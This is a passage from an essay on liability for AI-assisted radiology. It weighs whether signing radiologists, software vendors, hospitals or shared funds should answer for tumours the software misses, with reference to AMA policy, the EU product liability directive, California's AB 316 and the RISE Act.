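Bulk signing in (d) fails because nobody can catch an error in an image they haven't opened. A physician could still control the program in another sense, by testing it, restricting it to suitable X-rays and checking samples. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control doesn't always require a person to approve each action. Suppose the program clears 10,000 X-rays a year and is wrong about 20 of them. A random 10% sample would contain two of the errors on average, with about a 12% chance of containing none. The sample can show whether the program's error rate is acceptable, but it doesn't help most of the 20 patients. The physician can honestly answer for approving and monitoring the program, as long as the signature claims no more than that.

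When nobody signs an automated report, no radiologist can become a crumple zone, but the treating doctor might. A family doctor who trusted the report and sent a patient home would be the person closest to the harm. Unsigned reporting is defensible only if the vendor and the hospital have accepted responsibility for the result beforehand.

### Can someone fairly answer for what they did not control?

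A person who guarantees a friend's loan cannot control whether the friend repays it, yet few people think it unfair when the bank collects from the guarantor. Radiologists also accept their role voluntarily, know that it carries risk and earn a good income from it. On this view, the test overstates the importance of control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven support the objection, even though their theory is about control. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the result. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when the crash happens, but is responsible for the earlier decision to drink. They also note that some forms of legal responsibility, such as strict liability, require much less control than criminal guilt.

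The comparison with a guarantor works better for money than for blame. A bank can collect from a guarantor without accusing them of doing anything wrong, but a malpractice finding is a judgment that the radiologist did something wrong, and a medical board may act on the same facts. The objection could justify making radiologists pay for errors they had no chance of catching, but not calling them careless.

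In a fair guarantee, the guarantor also knows the size of the debt, can refuse, and can usually try to recover the money from the borrower. A radiologist may not know how often the program fails or have had any say in buying it, and may have no claim against the vendor. The radiologist's pay should also reflect the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misses caused by the software lead to one successful claim per 100,000 scans, at an average cost of $500,000. The expected cost is then $5 a scan, or $100,000 a year for a radiologist who signs 20,000 scans. Malpractice insurance would normally cover the claims, but a hospital that wants the radiologist to act as guarantor should be willing to pay the extra premium.

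The coin toss comparison suggests that whoever decided to rely on the software is accountable. That is the radiologist if they own the practice and bought the program, as Nixon and Saylor did with their heart screening software. If the radiologist is an employee and the hospital switched the software on, the hospital is mostly accountable.

Employees still have some duty to ask questions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that pilots should check before flying whether the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips this check and later can't avoid a collision may be responsible because of the earlier failure. But pilots also depend on engineers and inspectors, and responsibility shifts to them if they did their work badly. Designers also have a duty to make such checks possible. A radiologist should therefore ask for a program's miss rate and threshold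 before working with it, and a vendor that refuses to provide them has little basis for blaming the radiologist for not knowing them.

So the objection succeeds against a radiologist who chose the software on good information and set their own pace. For most employed radiologists, it is a better argument for making the hospital pay.

### Does one accountable person protect patients?

A patient harmed by a wrong report benefits from having a named doctor who must explain it. Rishi Seth, a radiologist, warns that "when the radiologist is removed, the clear chain of accountability disappears" (*Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk -- it moves it to patients*). Hospitals, providers and vendors could then dispute who was responsible. Seth works for Rad AI, which sells radiology software, but his concern is sound, because when several organisations share a duty, each can assume that another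 is doing the work.

Personal accountability may also make people more careful. Sterz and colleagues think that having to explain themselves could motivate supervisors to stay attentive and well informed, and Dratsch suggested the same remedy for automation bias.

Neither argument requires the signer to be the only one held accountable. Under the test, the radiologist's name stays on the report, and the question is what happens to the other parties afterwards. Seth also writes that vendors disclaim responsibility for diagnoses, so the chain may be clear only because it stops at the radiologist. A vendor that never has to explain a missed tumour has less reason to improve the program, however careful the signer becomes.

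A signature's effect on care probably depends on whether the signer has a real choice. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people supervised an automated system involved in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw themselves as less of a cause of the crash. If radiologists react the same way, a hospital that gives them only thirty seconds to review and sign a report may weaken the sense of responsibility it relies on. The effect may be smaller for radiologists reading real scans, who have more training and more at stake than people in an experiment.

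Liability can also discourage the signing doctor from disagreeing with the software. Crootof and colleagues cite an argument by Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau that, once medical software performs well enough, following it could become the standard of care. Doctors would then be liable for harm caused by departing from it, and their involvement would mean less as they deferred more and their skills faded. Patients would still have a named doctor, but one with a strong incentive to repeat what the software reported. In 2023, Crootof and colleagues thought this was some way off.

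### Does the concept excuse careless physicians?

Any radiologist who misses a tumour could claim to have been a moral crumple zone. Research on automation bias makes the claim plausible even when the radiologist hardly looked at the scan, and a patient's lawyer may struggle to disprove it.

The test is stricter than that. Its first question concerns an attentive and competent signer, so a radiologist who never opened the scan cannot use ignorance as a defence. The radiologist had control and didn't use it. Someone who chose to sign too fast is also responsible because of that earlier choice, as the drunk driver is. Elish's concept would not help Radiologist A at The Radiology Group.

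It is harder to judge a radiologist who opened the scan, spent a normal amount of time on it and missed a tumour the software hadn't marked. A viewing log can't show whether the software had narrowed the radiologist's search or the radiologist was distracted. Having other radiologists reread the scan can show how often careful readers miss the tumour, but not why this one did. Some careless misses will therefore look like misses caused by the software, and the test will be too lenient to a few signers.

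The greater risk is to the patient. If a court accepts that the software misled the radiologist, and the patient can't win against the vendor or the hospital, the patient gets no compensation for a tumour that somebody should have found. Evidence that the software contributed to a miss should therefore lead to questions for the parties that built it, bought it and set the workload before anyone uses that evidence to excuse the radiologist.

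## Who else could carry the liability, and would that help?

If a court excuses a radiologist because the software contributed to a missed tumour, the patient will go uncompensated unless someone else pays. Physicians, legislators and legal scholars have proposed that the vendor, the hospital or a shared fund pay. A good rule would put liability on whoever controlled what went wrong, leave radiologists with a reason to search the scan, and still compensate the injured patient. These aims can conflict. A law that barred suits against radiologists would protect those who never opened the scan as well as those whom the software misled, and every patient would have to prove a case against a software company.

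| Proposal | How it moves liability | Main backers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association (AMA) policy | Protects physicians who use a tool as intended; makes developers and organisations that require the tool liable | AMA | Needs legislation |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Lets patients sue the maker of defective software without proving carelessness | European Union | Applies from 9 December 2026 |
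| Vendor-insured systems | The vendor accepts liability for a program that works without a physician | Digital Diagnostics, Doctronic | In use for eye screening and prescription renewals |
| Enterprise liability | The hospital alone is liable for negligence in its care | Some legal scholars | Exists in some public health systems |
| California's AB 316 | Stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy | California legislature | In force since 1 January 2026 |
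| RISE Act | Protects developers whose tools professionals use | Senator Cynthia Lummis | Pending in the US Senate |

### The American Medical Association's plan

In October 2026 the AMA, the largest organisation of American physicians, published an issue brief on liability for clinical AI. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the brief assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. The AMA's argument is close to Elish's. It objects to making physicians the safeguard against AI harming patients when much of the software's development and deployment is outside their control.

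*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which could undo other reforms. Suppose a new law made a vendor liable for a tumour its program had left unmarked, but the licence obliged the radiology group to cover the vendor's losses. The vendor would compensate the patient and then recover the money from the group, so the group would still bear the cost.

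In November the AMA adopted a policy asking for legislation, and *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes its main demands. Federal and state laws would protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Developers would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible if they required the use of a specific product and it caused a harmful error.

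The rule about required tools matches liability to control well, because whoever orders radiologists to use a program could have chosen a different one. AMA principles that predate the November policy, reported by Nashville Medical News, would have assigned "all applicable liability" to whoever issues such a mandate.

A hospital rarely needs to issue an order, though. It can install a program that displays marks on every chest X-ray and tell radiologists they are free to ignore the marks. If the law counted only written orders, the hospital could escape liability by calling the program optional. A court would do better to ask whether the radiologist could have read the scan without the software's result on the screen.

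Making the hospital fully liable would also go too far, because a radiologist who has to use a program still decides how carefully to look, and the hospital's order doesn't excuse signing unread drafts. The change might make little difference for employed radiologists, since the hospital usually pays for their negligence already. It would matter more for independent radiology groups and in cases where an insurer requires the tool.

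### What does it mean to use software "as intended"?

The AMA's main protection depends on this phrase, and the vendor writes the instructions. Suppose the manual for a chest X-ray program tells radiologists to read the whole image and never to treat the absence of a mark as reassurance. Under a strict interpretation, a radiologist who missed a visible tumour failed to follow the manual, so the protection would disappear in the cases it was meant for. Under a loose interpretation, anyone who ran the program on the right type of scan would qualify, including a radiologist who barely looked at the image.

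Legislators could avoid both results by making the protection depend on what the radiologist did. The evidence could be a saved first opinion or a viewing log, together with a blinded rereading of the disputed scan. A rule like this would protect only radiologists who were misled.

The AMA supports its case with an example from outside radiology, in which an AI system recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis that the physician may be unable to check. The argument is weaker for a radiologist, who can check the scan.

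The association also wants physicians to stay in charge. According to the AMA's announcement, delegates at its June 2026 annual meeting adopted policies that describe AI as an assistive tool under physician oversight and not "an autonomous decision-maker". The two positions are compatible, because someone can oversee a system without being able to catch every error. But physicians who insist on oversight are claiming some control, which will make it harder for them to deny having any when a patient is harmed.

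The June policies do try to give physicians better means of oversight. They call on the association to establish standards for decision-support tools, such as requiring them to cite their evidence and explain their results (Pierce 2026, *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*). In radiology, these features may help with false flags, but an explanation of a mark can't help with a tumour the tool didn't mark.

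### Would the patient still get paid?

The AMA argues that liability should fall on manufacturers and vendors, and possibly on health systems that require the tool. The weakest part of this plan is its effect on patients. Most patients who sue now rely on showing that a physician was careless. If the law removed that claim, they would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect harmed them, which plaintiffs in the cases Mello and Guha reviewed struggled to do. Unless the law also made this easier to prove, some patients who would win today would get nothing.

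Mandatory insurance would solve a different problem, which is that a small developer, like Multidata in the Panama case, can lose a lawsuit and be unable to pay. Buyers now have to negotiate for this protection. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of training slides from NSO, which arranges malpractice insurance for nurses, advises nurses to "take advantage of the buyer's market" and bargain for indemnification, adequate developer insurance and freedom from the vendor's disclaimers. A legal minimum would help small practices that can't negotiate these terms.

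Insurers might also push developers to improve the software by charging more to cover programs that miss more tumours. They would have little reason to do so while almost every claim goes to the physician, so this benefit depends on patients being able to sue developers successfully.

The AMA represents the people who would benefit most from the plan, but it also argues from patients' interests. In its comments on the federal government's AI action plan, it wrote that worries about liability "create hesitation around adoption". If software finds more cancers, as it did in the Swedish trial, physicians who avoid it out of fear of liability may be harming patients.

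### What do hospitals and device makers want?

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because it is hard to find flaws in a "black box". But good monitoring needs both the vendor and the hospital. The vendor knows how it trained the program and can compare results from many customers. The program can do worse on one hospital's patients or scanners than on another's, and the hospital has the later biopsies and scans that would reveal this.

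The FDA is considering a new framework for AI-enabled devices, though it regulates only software that counts as a medical device. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the agency to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes monitoring products after they go on sale if the burden would not depend on the product's risk. That objection also affects liability, because a patient or radiologist trying to prove that a program failed needs the data such monitoring would produce.

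The dispute is sharper over AI agents, which act with less supervision than image-reading software. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI laboratories over who will control the agents and take responsibility for them. He said that for now the health system is responsible when something goes wrong. This can be true alongside the AMA's complaint, because the hospital often pays for a mistake that the law attributes to the physician.

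### The European Union's new product rules

Since 1985, European law has held manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless, but it was never clear that software counted as a product. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), a white paper from a project on clinical decision support, notes that the law's weakness in dealing with AI is widely recognised. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 rules and defines software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's own computers or on the vendor's servers.

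A patient still has to prove that the product was defective, that he or she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive makes this easier to prove in several ways:

- A patient who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.
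- The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.
- If a product is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. The directive's preamble lists machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of complexity. Patients can benefit from the last rule without explaining how an AI system works.

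Suppose a program leaves a lung tumour unmarked, and the radiologist misses it too. One missed tumour is not an obvious malfunction, so the patient's lawyer would ask for the vendor's test results. If these showed that the program missed 30% of tumours of that size, when the vendor had documented a miss rate of 10%, a court could well find that the program was probably defective. If the program had performed as documented, the claim against the vendor would probably fail, and the patient would have to show that the radiologist or the hospital was careless.

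So the directive makes vendors liable for bad programs, or for programs they describe badly, but usually not when a good program misses something it is known to miss. This matches liability to control fairly well, because the vendor determines how accurate the program is and what to promise in its documentation.

The directive also does not let a vendor reduce its liability to the patient because someone else's act or omission, such as the signing radiologist's, contributed to the harm. If a defective program and a careless radiologist both caused the injury, the patient can recover full compensation from the vendor, which can then seek a contribution from the radiologist's side under national law. The vendor cannot exclude its liability to the patient by contract. The radiologist remains liable for negligence, so the new rules add a defendant without removing the reason to read carefully.

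They also cover updates, which Lawton's earlier article identified as a gap in British law. A manufacturer stays liable for defects caused by updates under its control, or by its failure to provide an update needed for safety. But it can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. AI vendors are likely to use this defence unless national law removes it.

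Patients won't notice the change quickly. The directive covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, so a program that a hospital installed in 2024 stays under the old rules unless someone modifies it substantially. Cancers that the newer programs miss may take years to be discovered. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

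Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law by the same date. Germany's cabinet, for example, approved a bill in December 2025. If a state is late, a patient generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Its courts still have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the state may owe compensation for the delay. Patients harmed by the same program could therefore have different rights for a while, depending on where they live.

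In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI, so claims against hospitals and radiologists remain under each country's ordinary negligence rules. Neither reform applies in the United Kingdom, which has left the EU.

### Vendors that insure their own systems

The vendor Digital Diagnostics both controls its eye-screening program and accepts liability for it. Staff at a doctor's office photograph a diabetic patient's retinas, and the program reports whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. No specialist reads the photographs, so there is no signing physician to blame if the program misses diabetic eye disease. The FDA authorised the program in 2018 after a trial in which it caught 87% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it.

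Doctronic, a newer example, is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah and has obtained malpractice insurance, Tanner reports. When the test began in January 2026, physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the program worked alone. Anderson said Utah was considering shared liability, and he thought Doctronic's insurance might be a sign that more technology companies would accept a share.

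Both companies took on narrow tasks. The eye program looks for one disease, and a renewal usually repeats a decision that a physician has already made. A program that clears chest X-rays is harder to insure because it has to rule out many diseases. The program in the earlier example clears 10,000 X-rays a year and is wrong about 20. If one in 100 of those errors led to a successful claim averaging $500,000, the claims would cost $10 per X-ray, roughly what Medicare pays a radiologist to read one. If only one in 1,000 did, they would cost $1. An insurer needs to know which rate is more accurate, but there are hardly any claims to base an estimate on.

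A treating doctor remains responsible for acting on the result, for instance by referring a patient whose eye screening was positive, but nobody has to pretend to have checked the program's reading. The patient can also get paid, up to the policy limit. However, the arrangement is voluntary, so a vendor could drop its insurance or exclude some kinds of error.

The AMA's policy has long been that developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for their failures, including by carrying medical liability insurance. But many physicians don't want such systems. A resolution put to the AMA (2026) called for it to draft model laws against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care, and for the Federation of State Medical Boards to be stopped from enabling AI "providers" to get their own licences. Its supporters may be right that the technology is not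 ready. They also have a financial interest in keeping a physician involved, and each physician who stays involved is another person who can be blamed when a program fails.

### Making the hospital liable

Under enterprise liability, a patient harmed by negligent care sues only the hospital, not the individual radiologist. Hospitals are already liable for their employees, and this rule would also make them liable for radiologists from independent groups.

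Nicholson Price, who also co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, and Glenn Cohen proposed this approach for AI in *Locating Liability for Medical AI* (2024). They argued that hospitals need to test and monitor medical AI locally because its performance can vary greatly from one place to another. A hospital can do this only if it has the necessary information, so Price and Cohen would shift the liability to the developer if it keeps that information secret.

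The idea fits the radiologist's situation well, because the hospital usually makes most of the choices that affect a reading. The hospital doesn't control the vendor's model, but it can refuse to buy it, and a hospital that expects to pay damages for missed tumours has a reason to ask for miss rates before signing the contract.

Physicians have not always welcomed this protection. The Clinton administration considered enterprise liability for its health reform in 1993, but retreated to a pilot project after physicians' groups and insurers objected. Doctors feared that hospitals would supervise them more closely if hospitals bore all the liability. They were probably right, although closer supervision of how people use AI might be useful.

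Some public health systems already cover their doctors' liability. A patient injured by a negligent doctor at a US veterans' hospital sues the federal government instead of the doctor. In England, the NHS trust normally pays, though the doctor is still the one found at fault.

Would radiologists become careless if patients couldn't sue them? Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied a more extreme case in *Defensive Medicine* (2019). Active-duty members of the US military treated at military hospitals could not sue for negligence at all. Frakes and Gruber compared their care with the care of patients who could sue, and used the closure of base hospitals to separate the effect of the rule from other differences. Immunity lowered spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. They called the evidence suggestive, and we can infer little from it about how carefully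 someone searches a scan. Still, enterprise liability should be safer than the military rule because the hospital remains liable and can retrain or dismiss a radiologist who signs without looking.

If the hospital carried the liability, a patient would have one defendant that can usually pay, and would not lose money while the hospital and the radiologist's group argued over their shares of the fault. But the hospital would be liable only if someone had been negligent. If the software misled a careful radiologist and the hospital had tested it properly, the patient would get nothing from the hospital.

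### Pooling the risk

A single large award could badly damage a small hospital. In England, the NHS spreads such losses through its Clinical Negligence Scheme for Trusts, which pays claims from the trusts' yearly contributions. If every trust contributed the same amount, careful trusts would subsidise careless ones. The scheme reduces this problem in maternity care by collecting an extra 10% and refunding it to trusts that complete ten safety measures. A similar refund could reward hospitals that measure how often their radiologists catch the software's errors.

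A shared fund could pay patients without requiring anyone to prove fault. In *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* (2021), Maliha and colleagues listed no-fault systems among the options for medical AI. The US vaccine injury programme pays people with certain injuries without requiring them to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. It is funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

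Such a fund would be the best option for patients whose radiologist and vendor had both acted reasonably, but it would have to decide which missed tumours qualify. A vaccine injury is often a recognisable reaction soon after a dose, but a missed tumour looks the same whether the software or the radiologist's tiredness caused the miss. The fund would have to either have experts reread every disputed scan or pay for all missed tumours, including those unrelated to software. A flat fee per scan would also give vendors no reason to improve their programs, so the fee would have to rise with each program's miss rate.

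### The York white paper

The white paper by Lawton and colleagues is more cautious than the AMA, which wants to take physicians out of many claims. The white paper advises health systems to use AI that gives clinicians information, such as a risk score, and to wait for product liability reform before using AI that recommends a decision. After reform, the clinician would remain responsible, but the people who design, develop and deploy the system would share the liability. The white paper calls this "clinician responsibility plus".

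The recommendations come from simulated consultations in which NHS clinicians decided, for example, whether a patient should start insulin or have a caesarean section. Actors played the patients. The clinicians used different versions of a simulated AI tool and generally preferred the one that presented relevant figures without recommending a decision. Clinicians and patient representatives widely agreed that the clinician would be liable if something went wrong. One clinician said they would not put their medical licence "on the line" because of a model's statistics.

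The simulations also help explain why formal permission to disagree with software may not be enough. In an Alan Turing Institute survey of 929 doctors, 54% were confident they could ignore an AI recommendation they disagreed with. Clinicians in the simulations were much less comfortable when they faced such a recommendation. Several said they doubted themselves, and one felt under pressure to start a patient on insulin.

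For radiology, the distinction between information and recommendations would allow software that marks suspicious areas but hold back AI-drafted reports. This distinction is less reliable than it looks. Taib's readers used software that only marked and scored areas, and they still missed many cancers they had found without it. An unmarked area can work as a recommendation to move on, even if the vendor never describes it that way. One of the white paper's examples of a clinician feeling guilty about disagreeing also comes from the version without a recommendation.

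A hospital that waits would also give up the time that AI drafting can save. Waiting would not help injured patients either, because until the law changes they would still have to prove that the clinician was careless.

The project team worked with a small number of clinicians on treatment decisions, so radiologists may not share the preference for bare information. The MPS Foundation, which funded the work, has links to the Medical Protection Society, an organisation that defends doctors against claims. Even so, the white paper rejects exempting clinicians from liability, and it recommends that vendors tell them about the limits of a program's training data and its decision thresholds. A radiologist needs these facts to know when an unmarked image is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

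### California's ban on one defence

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This prevents a company from treating its own program as an independent wrongdoer for which nobody has to answer.

AB 316 will have little effect on most radiology cases, because vendors of supervised software can still blame the radiologist who signed. The law expressly lets defendants dispute causation and argue that someone else was at fault. California also makes each defendant pay only its own percentage of the damages for pain and suffering. If a vendor persuades the jury that the radiologist was 80% to blame, it owes 20% of that part of the award. Under the new European rules, the vendor of a defective program would owe the patient the full amount.

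AB 316 matters more where software clears scans without a radiologist, since the vendor and the hospital would have no signing physician to blame. It also applies to users, so a radiologist can't escape liability by arguing that the software acted on its own.

### The RISE Act

A bill in the US Senate would move liability in the opposite direction from the AMA's plan. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil liability for their products' errors when a "learned professional", such as a physician or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client.

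Developers would get this protection only if they published, and kept up to date, a description of the model, the specification that governs its behaviour, and documentation of its known failures. The protection would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud. Lummis presented the bill as an exchange in which developers disclose enough for professionals to make informed decisions, and professionals remain responsible for their own judgement.

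The disclosure would be valuable because a radiologist who knows that a program misses a quarter of small tumours is in a better position to find them, though the miss rate doesn't show where they are. That knowledge would also bring the radiologist closer to meeting Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. But the bill would let the radiologist's signature shield the vendor from liability, even if the radiologist had no choice about the software or too little time to check it.

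The bill would leave physicians with a strong reason to be careful, perhaps so strong that they would order unnecessary tests. Patients would lose a defendant, so in a state that limits malpractice awards, a badly injured patient like Michael Taylor, whose grandmother sued Cerner over its ordering software, might be unable to recover losses above the limit from the software's maker.

Legislators could require disclosure without granting immunity in return. The AMA's November policy would require developers to disclose performance data and keep them liable. The RISE Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, but a later Congress could take up its disclosure rules without the immunity.
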